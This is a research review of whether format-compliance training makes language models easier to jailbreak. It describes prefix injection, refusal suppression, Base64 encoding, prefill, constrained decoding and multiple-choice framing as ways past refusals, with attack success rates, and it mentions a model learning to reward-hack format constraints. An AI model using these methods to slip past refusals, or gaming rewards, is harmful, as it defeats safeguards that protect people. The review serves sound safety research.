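# Does Training Strict Format Compliance Make Language Models Easier to Jailbreak?

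## What strict format compliance is and how models learn it

Strict format compliance means meeting every stated requirement for an answer's form, such as its structure, length or opening words. Businesses want it from language models because other software often reads the answer next, and a program that needs a date breaks when it gets a sentence instead. Developers therefore train models to meet these requirements. They also train them to refuse harmful requests, and the two aims can conflict because a required format can leave no room for a refusal. Some researchers hold that format training weakens safety for this reason. Others blame safety training that never covered formatted requests, or software that forces the output into a format regardless of what the model has learned.

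### One request and its score

Suppose a user asks how to repot a houseplant and adds three demands. The whole answer must be valid JSON (a notation for labelled data that programs can read), it must run to at most 50 words, and it must contain the word "drainage" at least twice. Each of these is a verifiable constraint: a demand on the output that a short program can check. A model might produce this:

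```
Here is the answer you asked for:
{"steps": ["Choose a pot with drainage holes.", "Add fresh soil.", "Set the plant in, fill the gaps and water until the drainage holes drip."]}
```

The checking program has three small functions. The first runs a JSON parser on the text, which fails at the first word because "Here" cannot begin a JSON document. The second splits the text at spaces and line breaks and counts 31 words, well under the limit. The third finds "drainage" twice. The answer meets two of the three constraints, but the user wanted all three, so it fails.

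*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built on this principle that became the standard test of the skill. It uses 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that code can check, and avoids instructions like "write with a funny tone", where readers may disagree about whether an answer complies. Each answer is scored by two standards. The strict standard checks the text as written. The loose standard also checks versions with the markdown emphasis, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and accepts the answer if any version passes. The houseplant answer passes the loose standard because the parser accepts its second line alone. Zhou and colleagues used the loose score only as a supplement, since deleting a line can also bring an overlong answer under its limit. In late 2023,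 GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict standard, and Google's PaLM 2 S did so in 43.1%.

None of the three functions checks whether the advice is good. A JSON object containing only the word "drainage" twice would get full marks. So would a formatted refusal, meaning a refusal that also meets the format the user asked for. Here, that would be a short JSON object that declines to help and includes the keyword. Other constraints leave less room for refusal. One in IFEval requires the model to answer with one of a given list of options, so a refusal can comply only if it is on the list. Another requires the model to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else, which fixes how the answer opens.

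### How models learn to answer and to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the first few words of an answer can strongly influence whether the model goes on to help or refuse.

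Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, and each adjustment makes the tokens of an example slightly more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, a program scores them, and each adjustment makes the answers scored as correct more likely. The program might compare a number with an answer key, run code against its tests, or apply the three functions from the houseplant example.

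Safety training uses the same methods for harmful requests. Developers train a model on examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it is likely to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help with a request it was trained to refuse.

Researchers measure how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge. The judge can be a person or a trained classifier, but it is often a second language model that reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer really provides the harmful help. A simpler method searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. This keyword scoring counts nonsense as harmful help, and it counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal.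 It is even less reliable for formatted requests, because a JSON object whose only field reads "declined" contains no stock phrase and so counts as a successful attack. Researchers who score answers this way could conclude that format demands break safety even if the model refused every time.

Language-model judges also differ in how they score the same answer. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three of them score identical answers for how well they followed instructions on matters like tone. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models. These judges were not scoring harm, but a difference of a few points between the ASRs in two separate studies may likewise be due to the choice of judge.

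### Rewarding obedience to constraints

By 2025 IFEval had lost most of its use as a test, with models as small as 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that these models had learned IFEval's 25 instruction types and little beyond them. They replaced it with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did well on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench.

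The same researchers then trained models to follow constraints better. They took requests from an existing SFT dataset and added one to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 further types written for training, none of which appears in IFBench. They used a table of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. The model wrote 16 answers to each of roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. A checking function scored every constraint in every answer, and the reward was the weighted sum of those scores, so an answer that met four of five constraints still received some reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

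Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, although IFBench never sets more than two at once. GRPO also outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. With the same prompts, checkers and starting model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%, but the gap shrank to about one point on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints.

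Code can easily check length and keywords, but users also ask for a certain style. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) therefore use code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else. The reward is the average of the two verdicts. A pilot test, in which the task was to pick the answer that followed its instructions better, showed that neither method was enough alone. Code was right on 60.6% of the pairs that depended on a constraint it could check, but on only 13.2% of those that depended on style or content. QwQ was right on 31.5% and 48.1%. To get training prompts, Peng and colleagues had a model write constraints that existing answers already met, which produced 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

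The gains in both studies were large:

| Starting model | Study | IFEval, before and after (%) | IFBench, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | Pyatkin and colleagues | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | Pyatkin and colleagues | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT only | Peng and colleagues | 68.4 → 84.5 | – |
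| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Peng and colleagues | 59.9 → 75.6 | – |

The two studies' scores do not match exactly. The finished Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scores 82.4% on IFEval in one and 79.7% in the other. Comparisons within each row are still sound.

Both groups checked for side effects on general benchmarks of chat quality, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Peng and colleagues found little loss and some gains. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the Tülu model's score for chat quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and that training had taught it to prioritize the constraint over the task, a form of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage). None of these general benchmarks contains harmful requests to refuse, so a model could keep the same scores and still start giving dangerous answers in correctly formatted JSON.

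Format training of this kind has since become part of ordinary model production, as in NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3 family. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company uses reinforcement learning to train instruction following at the same time as mathematics, programming and tool use. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes about 9,000 tasks, made for the smallest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, in which an answer earned the reward only if it exactly fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the structure that an output must have. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA extended the training from JSON to YAML, XML, TOML and CSV, and accuracy on a test of structured output rose from 78.6% to 82.1%.

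Other researchers now reuse Nano's training mixture of 93,244 tasks. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) scores an answer 1 if it meets all the listed constraints and 0 otherwise. Constraint and JSON tasks make up 182 of the 512 tasks in that study's test set, more than a third. These tasks are common, so if training on them affects refusals, it would do so in many models.

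### How well current models obey

Like IFEval before it, IFBench no longer separates the leading models, and this took less than a year. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, dropped it from its composite index in June 2026 for that reason. The company's *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company asks each of 294 questions five times and scores the answers by rule, so its figures may differ slightly from those of Pyatkin and colleagues. Such differences are far too small to explain a rise from below 50% to above 80%.

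Even the best models still often fail harder tests, mainly because these tests combine several constraints. Xu and colleagues spread one to three constraints from IFBench over a conversation of four to ten user turns and required the final answer to satisfy all of them. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The 14 did not include the newest flagship models. With three constraints, most models' success rate was about a third of what it was with one. The failures were not due to forgetting, since longer conversations did not measurably lower success and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

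In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on drafting documents under many constraints and gave partial credit. When each constraint applied to a single section, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88. When every constraint applied to the whole text, their scores fell to 0.71, 0.84 and 0.65 respectively.

Simple format demands matter more for jailbreaks than complex ones. An attacker may only need the model to obey one demand once, rather than follow three constraints over ten turns, and current models handle that simple case best.

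### Four places to impose a format

Talk of "making a model answer in JSON" covers four different operations, and only one of them is training.

The simplest way to get a particular format is to ask for it in the prompt, as the houseplant user did. The request is only part of the model's input, and the model may ignore it. Prefix injection attacks use this method. The attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a given phrase, typically a cheerful agreement to help, and the attack works only if the model does so.

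A prefill removes that condition because whoever runs the model writes the first words of its answer, and the model continues as though it had generated them. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do this, and some commercial services have offered it as a feature. The resulting text may look just like the output of a successful prefix injection, but the model did not follow an instruction to write the opening words.

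With constrained decoding, the format sits in the software that picks the tokens. At every step the software works out which tokens the schema or grammar still permits, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t* and *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the software draws from

*p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u)*, summed over all *u* in *A*, if *t* is in *A*, and *p′(t) = 0* otherwise.

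Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a token that would start a plain-prose refusal and 2% to an opening brace. If the schema permits only the brace, the decoder always outputs the brace. The model can still refuse later if the schema has a free-text field. Without one, the model cannot express a refusal, however strongly safety training taught it to refuse, so forcing the output format is itself an attack.

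Finally, developers can train the model to follow formats, using SFT or reinforcement learning. Of the four methods, only this one changes the model's weights, so the change is present in every later conversation, including those where nobody mentions a format.

The four can be combined in practice. A company may train a model on schemas, describe the schema in the prompt and also enforce it in the decoder. If a harmful request then succeeds, we can't tell from that alone which layer was responsible. Training should matter most for format demands in the prompt, because whether those are met depends entirely on the model. There is less reason to expect training to matter for a prefill, or for an enforced schema with no room for a refusal, because these would force the same tokens on a model with no format training.

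### The comparison the question calls for

To find out whether format training makes a model easier to jailbreak, one needs the same model with and without that training, the same safety data in both versions, and a set of harmful requests that each version gets twice, once plainly and once with a format demand in the prompt. Prefills and constrained decoding stay off. That gives four attack success rates:

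| | Plain harmful request | Same request with a format demand |
|---|---|---|
| Without format training | *a* | *b* |
| With format training | *c* | *d* |

A study that reports only *c* and *d* can show that a format demand works as an attack on one model, but not that training is the reason, because the gap between plain and formatted requests may have been just as wide before training. The effect of training is *d − b* on formatted requests and *c − a* on plain ones. If the two increases are equal, the training has weakened refusals in general, which might happen with further training on almost any data. To help check for this, a study can add a second control, a version of the model given as much extra training on answers without format demands. If *d − b* is clearly larger than *c − a*, the damage is specific to formats, as one would expect if learned obedience were overriding refusal.

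Even then, *d* could exceed *b* simply because a model without format training botches the format and produces a fragment that the judge scores as harmless. The experimenter should therefore report how often each version met the format as well as how often it gave harmful help. If the safety data contain no refused requests in the trained formats, a high *d* may also reflect that gap, and adding such examples to the safety data for both versions would show whether it does.

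Released models rarely allow this comparison, because their developers train many things together or in sequence. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, reports a long stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in many environments, then a stage of software engineering, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, and any of the three could make the model refuse more or less often. But *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained one strong open model separately on each of five datasets, one of them made up of complex constraints, and compared each result with the untouched model on the same tasks with the same settings. The same procedure would fill in all four cells of the table if the test items included harmful requests and the safety data were held fixed.

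## The view that obeying a format competes with refusing

The argument that obeying formats conflicts with refusing harmful requests dates to July 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt asked in *Jailbroken* why jailbreaks still worked on models that companies had trained extensively for safety. Part of their answer was a problem they call competing objectives. A chat model goes through three kinds of training, which reward it for predicting how text continues, following users' instructions, and refusing harmful requests. These aims don't conflict when a user asks for a soup recipe, but an attacker can write a prompt that forces the model to either give harmful help or produce text that the first two kinds of training heavily penalize.

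They point to the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of its chat models. Put simply, the training looked for a model that maximizes

*reward − β × drift + γ × fit*

The reward is a score for how good people would find the answer, and a refusal can score well where refusing is right. Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since before this stage. Fit measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text. β and γ are the positive weights on drift and fit. A refusal where ordinary text would almost never contain one increases the reward but worsens drift and fit. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from what the training optimizes. They suggested that developers might have to build in human values from the first stage of training.

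### How a demand on form makes refusal unlikely

A prefix injection asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking opening, such as an enthusiastic promise of help. Instruction training penalizes models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to comply. In the ordinary text the model learned from, a refusal rarely comes right after such a promise, so the model then gives refusal words a low probability and continues helping.

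Refusal suppression bans the usual ingredients of a refusal, such as apologies, disclaimers and certain common words, but doesn't dictate how the response begins. Some of these bans are verifiable constraints, like the keyword rules in IFEval. A model that obeys them gives less probability to the tokens that normally start a refusal, which leaves more for tokens that start an answer. Once the model has started answering, it is unlikely to switch abruptly to a refusal, for the same reason as after a cheerful prefix.

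A style demand can hinder refusals even if it has nothing to do with refusing. Wei and colleagues give the example of a ban on long words. By 2023, models had learned to refuse in a formal, professional tone, which is hard to keep up in short words, so the ban hinders refusals more than answers. A demand for JSON with only very short strings might work the same way.

Later researchers have kept this way of sorting attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) divides jailbreaks into seven families and places prefix injection and refusal suppression in the same one, called goal-conflicting attacks.

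### The 2023 experiment

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompt designs, including the plain request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They could only chat with the models, without access to the weights or training data. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests, 16 that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 and 16 from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke harmful output. This was a hard test because the companies had used such examples to guide their safety training.

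The researchers read the answers themselves and labelled each one a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. Reading by hand avoids the errors that keyword scoring makes with formatted refusals. They did not grade the quality of the harmful answers, so the rates show how often refusal failed and not how useful the help was. All three models are long out of date, and their scores are now history:

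| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Prefix injection with "Hello!" as the prefix | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Style: short words, no punctuation | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Style: JSON list of four-word strings | 34% | 9% | 28% |

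Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. But every demand that interfered with refusal raised GPT-4's rate well above its rate for the plain request.

Two of the rows are ablations, versions of an attack with one supposedly vital part changed. Like the original prefix, the "Hello!" prefix requires the model to open with given text, but a refusal can easily follow a greeting. With "Hello!", GPT-4 answered 2 of the 32 requests harmfully, compared with 7 for the original, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 1, compared with 9. The GPT-4 gap alone could be chance, but together the two results suggest that obeying a format does little harm if the format still allows a refusal.

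The other ablation replaced the bans with advice to consider apologizing and adding disclaimers, and none of the models gave a harmful answer. This is of limited use as a baseline because advice to apologize encourages refusal. The plain request is a fairer baseline, and GPT-4 gave 1 harmful answer with it, compared with 8 under refusal suppression.

The most successful attacks combined several techniques. One joined prefix injection and refusal suppression with Base64, a way of encoding text, and got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 56% of the requests and from Claude on 66%. Adding a style demand raised the rates to 69% and 84%. On 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the larger combination succeeded 86% of the time with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. These totals overstate what conflict alone can do, since Wei and colleagues attribute Base64's success to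 a gap in safety training, which never covered such input.

Claude's results on single attacks fit this view poorly. Prefix injection made obeying the format conflict with refusing, and Claude refused every time. The added instructions had not simply confused it, because it correctly answered a harmless control question under the same attack.

### The same kinds of attack on later models

*SafeWork-R1* (2025) sorts about 30 fixed jailbreak methods, along with some automated ones, by Wei and colleagues' two explanations. Single-message attacks based on competing objectives drew harmful answers about 7% of the time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10% from GPT-4o, 24% from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 29% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, as scored by an automated judge. These figures cover all competing-objectives attacks, which would include role play as well as format demands, so they give only a rough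 idea of how well format attacks still worked in 2025.

The broadest test of July 2026's flagship models is *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It combined 67 building blocks, including refusal suppression and requests wrapped in structured data such as JSON, into 1,500 jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced attacker chose the other 500 combinations, and none of those were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either. However, the test covered whole commercial services, which usually have filters around the model, so a filter may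 have stopped an attack that the model itself would have obeyed. The results also do not show how often each building block works alone.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) shows that a small open model can still fail almost completely, with prefix injection getting harmful answers from Falcon-Mamba-7B on 98% of requests. Bosco and Srinivasan also trained a simple detector to recognize harmful requests from the model's internal activity, including requests inside jailbreak templates. Steering the model towards refusal whenever the detector flagged a request cut the success rate to 5%. The model's internal activity therefore contained signs that the request was harmful even when the model answered it. That fits a refusal that lost a competition better than a failure to register the harm, though the model may not use a signal that a detector can read.

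Refusal suppression remains very effective against rules that a model has only been told to follow. In *SHAPE*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instructed models to act as mathematics tutors and withhold the solution from students who had not yet mastered the concepts, then added a refusal-suppression prompt based on the 2023 design. GPT-5's compliance with the rule fell only from 91% to 90%, but Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 94% to 32%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 99% to 17% and Qwen3-80B's from 99% to zero.

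Zhao and colleagues suspect that the attack worked because giving away an algebra answer is not dangerous, while general safety training targets things like toxic content, and nobody had trained the models to protect a tutoring rule. If they are right, a model that obeys formats can still refuse when a format conflicts with a rule, provided it has had enough training to keep that rule. However, they did not run the same attack with harmful requests, so their explanation is still a guess.

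Newer models also behave differently after a compliant opening. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) used a search program to find text that would make models begin by agreeing to help. Llama 2 and the newer Gemma 2 both withstood about 90% of these attacks. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 often wrote the agreeable opening and then gave an answer that was incomplete or missed the point of the request, for instance by turning it into a joke. This contradicts the second step of the 2023 account, in which a promise of help leads to actual help. But the protection was narrow. When Zhu and colleagues aimed for openings chosen to suit the particular model, the success rate against Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%.

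There is also evidence that conflicts unrelated to format can weaken refusal. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added statements to harmful requests that set one goal against another, such as helpfulness against harmlessness, and told the model which to prefer. On one set of requests, the attack success rate rose from 4% to 49% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, but only from 38% to 44% for a smaller Nemotron model. The added text also told the models to put their detailed answers in their reasoning, where a refusal in the final answer could no longer undo the harm, so the results don't separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of that instruction.

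### How obedience could turn refusals into answers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a format could do this without making the model any more willing to help. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time and answers it the other 5%. The attacker demands a format that 60% of the model's harmful answers would meet but only 2% of its refusals would, because most refusals are a paragraph of polite prose.

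Of all the outputs the model might give, harmful ones that fit the format make up 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030. Refusals that fit make up 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. Together that is 0.049, so if the model always meets the format and otherwise keeps its old preferences, the share of harmful answers is 0.030 / 0.049, or 61%. In general, with *h* as the original share of harmful answers, *a* as the share of harmful answers that fit and *r* as the share of refusals that fit,

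*harmful share = h·a / (h·a + (1 − h)·r)*

The figure rises because *a* is 30 times *r* in this example. If refusals fitted the format as often as answers, *a* and *r* would cancel and the figure would stay at 5%, however strict the format was. The "Hello!" ablation is close to this case, since a refusal can follow a greeting about as easily as an answer can.

Real models do not obey perfectly, so suppose that obedience multiplies the probability of every fitting output by a factor *k*, after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. This is a natural way to represent training. If reinforcement learning rewards fitting outputs and penalizes drift from the starting model, the ideal result of the training has exactly this form, with *k* growing as the reward grows relative to the penalty. The share of harmful answers then changes as follows:

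| Strength of obedience (*k*) | If 2% of refusals fit | If 20% of refusals fit | If 60% of refusals fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no added obedience) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 11% | 5% |
| 100 | 52% | 13% | 5% |
| Always obeys | 61% | 14% | 5% |

This gives the view a testable prediction. The more strongly a model obeys formats, the more often a format demand should jailbreak it, unless its refusals can meet the format as easily as its harmful answers can. In the first column, the jailbreak rate rises mostly at low levels of obedience and is already close to its ceiling by *k* = 100. Teaching the model to write formatted refusals could be a remedy, because it moves the model to the columns on the right, where even perfect obedience raises the rate little or not at all.

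The calculation assumes that the format only filters outputs the model might have produced anyway. But a real model can respond to a harmful request with a suspicious format demand by refusing more firmly or by ignoring the format. The calculation also assumes that *k* is the same for harmful requests as for the harmless ones on which developers usually train formats, and most of the dispute is about this second assumption.

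### Prompts compared, but not training runs

The main reply to this view is that Wei and colleagues compared prompts, not training runs. The same finished GPT-4 complied with 3% of harmful requests when they were plain and between 22% and 34% when they came with the demands described above. That shows a conflict, but not whether format training makes it worse. Testing that would also require running both kinds of request on a GPT-4 without such training, which nobody outside OpenAI could make. Wei and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the secrecy around these models limited them to "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

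Comparing different models does not supply the missing evidence. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar jailbreak rates for prefix injection and refusal suppression, and the ban on long words worked on 69% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 22% with GPT-4. The prediction might lead one to expect more jailbreaks from GPT-4, which was the more capable model in 2023 and could follow complex prompts that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. These results don't refute the prediction, though, because OpenAI had also given GPT-4 far more safety training.

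Supporters could point to Grok 4.3, which leads Artificial Analysis's IFBench ranking and was also vulnerable to universal jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues tested it. They could also cite the tutoring experiment, in which the stronger model of a family sometimes broke the rule far more often. Under refusal suppression, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the rule 17% of the time, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash kept it 82% of the time. But all three sizes of GPT-5 kept it at least 90% of the time. Models from different companies, and even of different sizes, differ in too many ways for such comparisons to show much about obedience.

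One before-and-after comparison comes closer, although it runs in the opposite direction, from safety training to format compliance. *SafeWork-R1* describes extensive further training of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, aimed largely at safety. Harmful answers under single-message competing-objectives attacks fell from 24% to 2%, and the model's IFEval score fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The paper calls the second change no significant drop, but 11 points is about as much as the Tülu model gained from Pyatkin and colleagues' training on constraints. A trade-off between obedience and refusal would produce this pattern, but so would long training with little format practice, since unpractised skills often fade. Even a real trade-off in this direction would not prove that adding format training to a safe model weakens its refusals.

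The view's defenders can answer that the mechanism makes such an effect likely. If training raises the probability of every output that fits the format, and refusals rarely fit, some refusals must turn into answers. That follows only if obedience learned on harmless requests carries over to harmful ones at full strength. A model could instead learn to follow formats for the requests it accepts and disregard them for the ones it refuses. Claude v1.3 behaved much like that under prefix injection, refusing every harmful request but still answering the harmless question, though the experiment did not test whether more format training would have changed this. In the terms of the calculation, Wei and colleagues showed that *r* can be much smaller than *a*, but they did not measure how training changes *k* when the request is harmful.

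## The view that safety training has not covered formatted requests

A second explanation is that safety training covers too few kinds of request. Developers teach refusal mostly with plainly worded requests, so a model may refuse a harmful question in ordinary prose yet answer it when it is written as a form, a piece of code or a test question. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalization, in the same 2023 paper that described competing objectives. A model learns to follow instructions from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller and less varied set of examples, so it can understand many kinds of input in which it was never taught to refuse harmful requests.

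Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64. When they encoded a harmful request and asked for an encoded answer, GPT-4 gave harmful help on 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 on 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. The stronger models had probably learned Base64 in pretraining, but their safety training is unlikely to have included such requests. The researchers expected the problem to grow with scale, since each new ability creates another kind of input for safety training to cover.

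They also list unusual output formats such as JSON as a likely gap in safety training. Their JSON attack on GPT-4 fits either explanation. The short strings it required left little room for a refusal, and GPT-4's training may also have included few refusals of requests for JSON.

The two explanations differ on what a format changes. In the invented example above, the model started with 95% refusals and 5% harmful answers, and the format only filtered that mix. If safety training has not covered formatted requests, the format changes the mix itself. Suppose the model refuses a request 95% of the time in prose but only 40% of the time as a JSON task. It answers the JSON version harmfully 60% of the time even at *k* = 1, with no added obedience. On this view, obedience is harmless once the safety data cover the formats in use.

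Recent papers give the same diagnosis in other terms. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns in its data. It proposes that attacks a model can resist individually may succeed when combined, because the combination is further from those patterns. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which changing the prompt's surface form makes the model less likely to refuse even though the harmful intent is the same.

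Results from Claude v1.3 were an early sign that covering a type of prompt in safety training works, and that the protection can be narrow. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed against it, including one that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless question in the same role-play prompt, and other kinds of attack still worked.

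### Harmful requests as test questions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested the effect of format on 14 models. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, 60 in each of five categories, including fraud, violence and privacy invasion, and translated them into English. Each question came with four harmful options and no option to refuse, but the model could still write a refusal in prose.

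The researchers put every question to the models in seven formats, most of which added a demand to the one before. These are the attack success rates (%) of four of the models on the Chinese questions:

| Format | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open question | 1.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| 2. Four options added | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| 3. Labelled as multiple choice | 7.0 | 11.0 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
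| 4. Instruction to pick the likeliest option | 21.7 | 56.0 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| 5. Detailed explanation as well | 31.0 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 1.7 |
| 6. Concrete procedure as well | 11.3 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 7. A better method too, if the model has one | 13.0 | 52.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o scored each answer using three differently worded sets of instructions, and the researchers settled any disagreement themselves. On a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o's scores matched human labels 96% of the time.

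Results from open and multiple-choice questions are still hard to compare. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that switching between the two formats moved models' scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points on otherwise identical test items, including tests of social bias and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras attributes the gap to the whole measuring procedure, not just the question format, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by using a language-model judge throughout, but what counts as harm still differs between their formats. An attack using an open question succeeds only if the model gives harmful help, whereas one using multiple choice succeeds if the model prefers one harmful option over another.

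For this reason they also measured severe harm, which they define as concrete procedures or information that makes the harmful act substantially easier. Averaged over all models, the share of answers judged severely harmful rose from 4.7% in the first format to 53.4% in the fifth on the Chinese questions, and from 5.0% to 51.7% on the English ones. Their instructions to the judge were looser than this definition, since they also accepted a reasoned explanation of why a harmful option would work, which the fifth format asks for. But the Chinese average had already reached 35% in the fourth format, which asks only for a choice, so the request for an explanation can't account for the whole rise.

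Severe harm then fell when the prompt demanded more, to 31.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in English by the seventh format. If models simply obeyed the prompt, a further demand for a procedure should have produced more harmful procedures. On the coverage view, severe harm fell because a question asking for concrete steps looks more like the plain how-to requests in safety training. The extra demand may also have made the harm more obvious, which strengthened the models' tendency to refuse relative to their tendency to obey. The fall was far from universal. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed above 90% on the English questions in the last two formats.

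Chen and colleagues themselves describe the result as a competition between following instructions and avoiding harm. They caution that their formats differ both in how strictly the model must make a choice and in how much it must elaborate, so the experiment cannot isolate a single cause.

### The options and the instruction to choose

Two further tests with GPT-4o removed one part of the fifth format at a time. Without the demand for an explanation, the attack success rate on the Chinese questions barely changed, from 31.0% to 30.0%. Without the options, it fell to 8.7%. The first result is a little odd, because the prompt now required only a letter, and the scoring rule excludes answers that give only a letter. Either GPT-4o explained its choices anyway or the judge counted some bare choices as harmful. The second result is easier to understand, because when the prompt already contains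 four harmful ideas, the model only has to choose among them.

The researchers also kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless, plausible ones. The rate of severe harm, which had been between 27% and 71% in four models, fell to 2% or less, although the models still usually chose an option. The multiple-choice format alone therefore did not produce the harm. But this result doesn't count against the competing-objectives explanation, because a harmless option lets the model both follow the format and stay safe.

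Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, separated the effect of the options from that of the instruction more cleanly. They used WMDP, a published set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused in open form, they measured the probability that its answer would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals. With only the question and options, that probability was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 in all three wordings they tried. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' figures for the same model, listing the options on the Chinese questions did not raise the rate of harmful answers.

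This is evidence for the competing view, because requiring a particular form of answer removed most of the refusals even though the question and options stayed the same. Epifantsev and colleagues also identified the attention heads (parts of the network that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to choosing a letter. Disabling ten of them raised the probability of a refusal from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling other randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This small increase did not occur in the other model they tested, Qwen3-8B.

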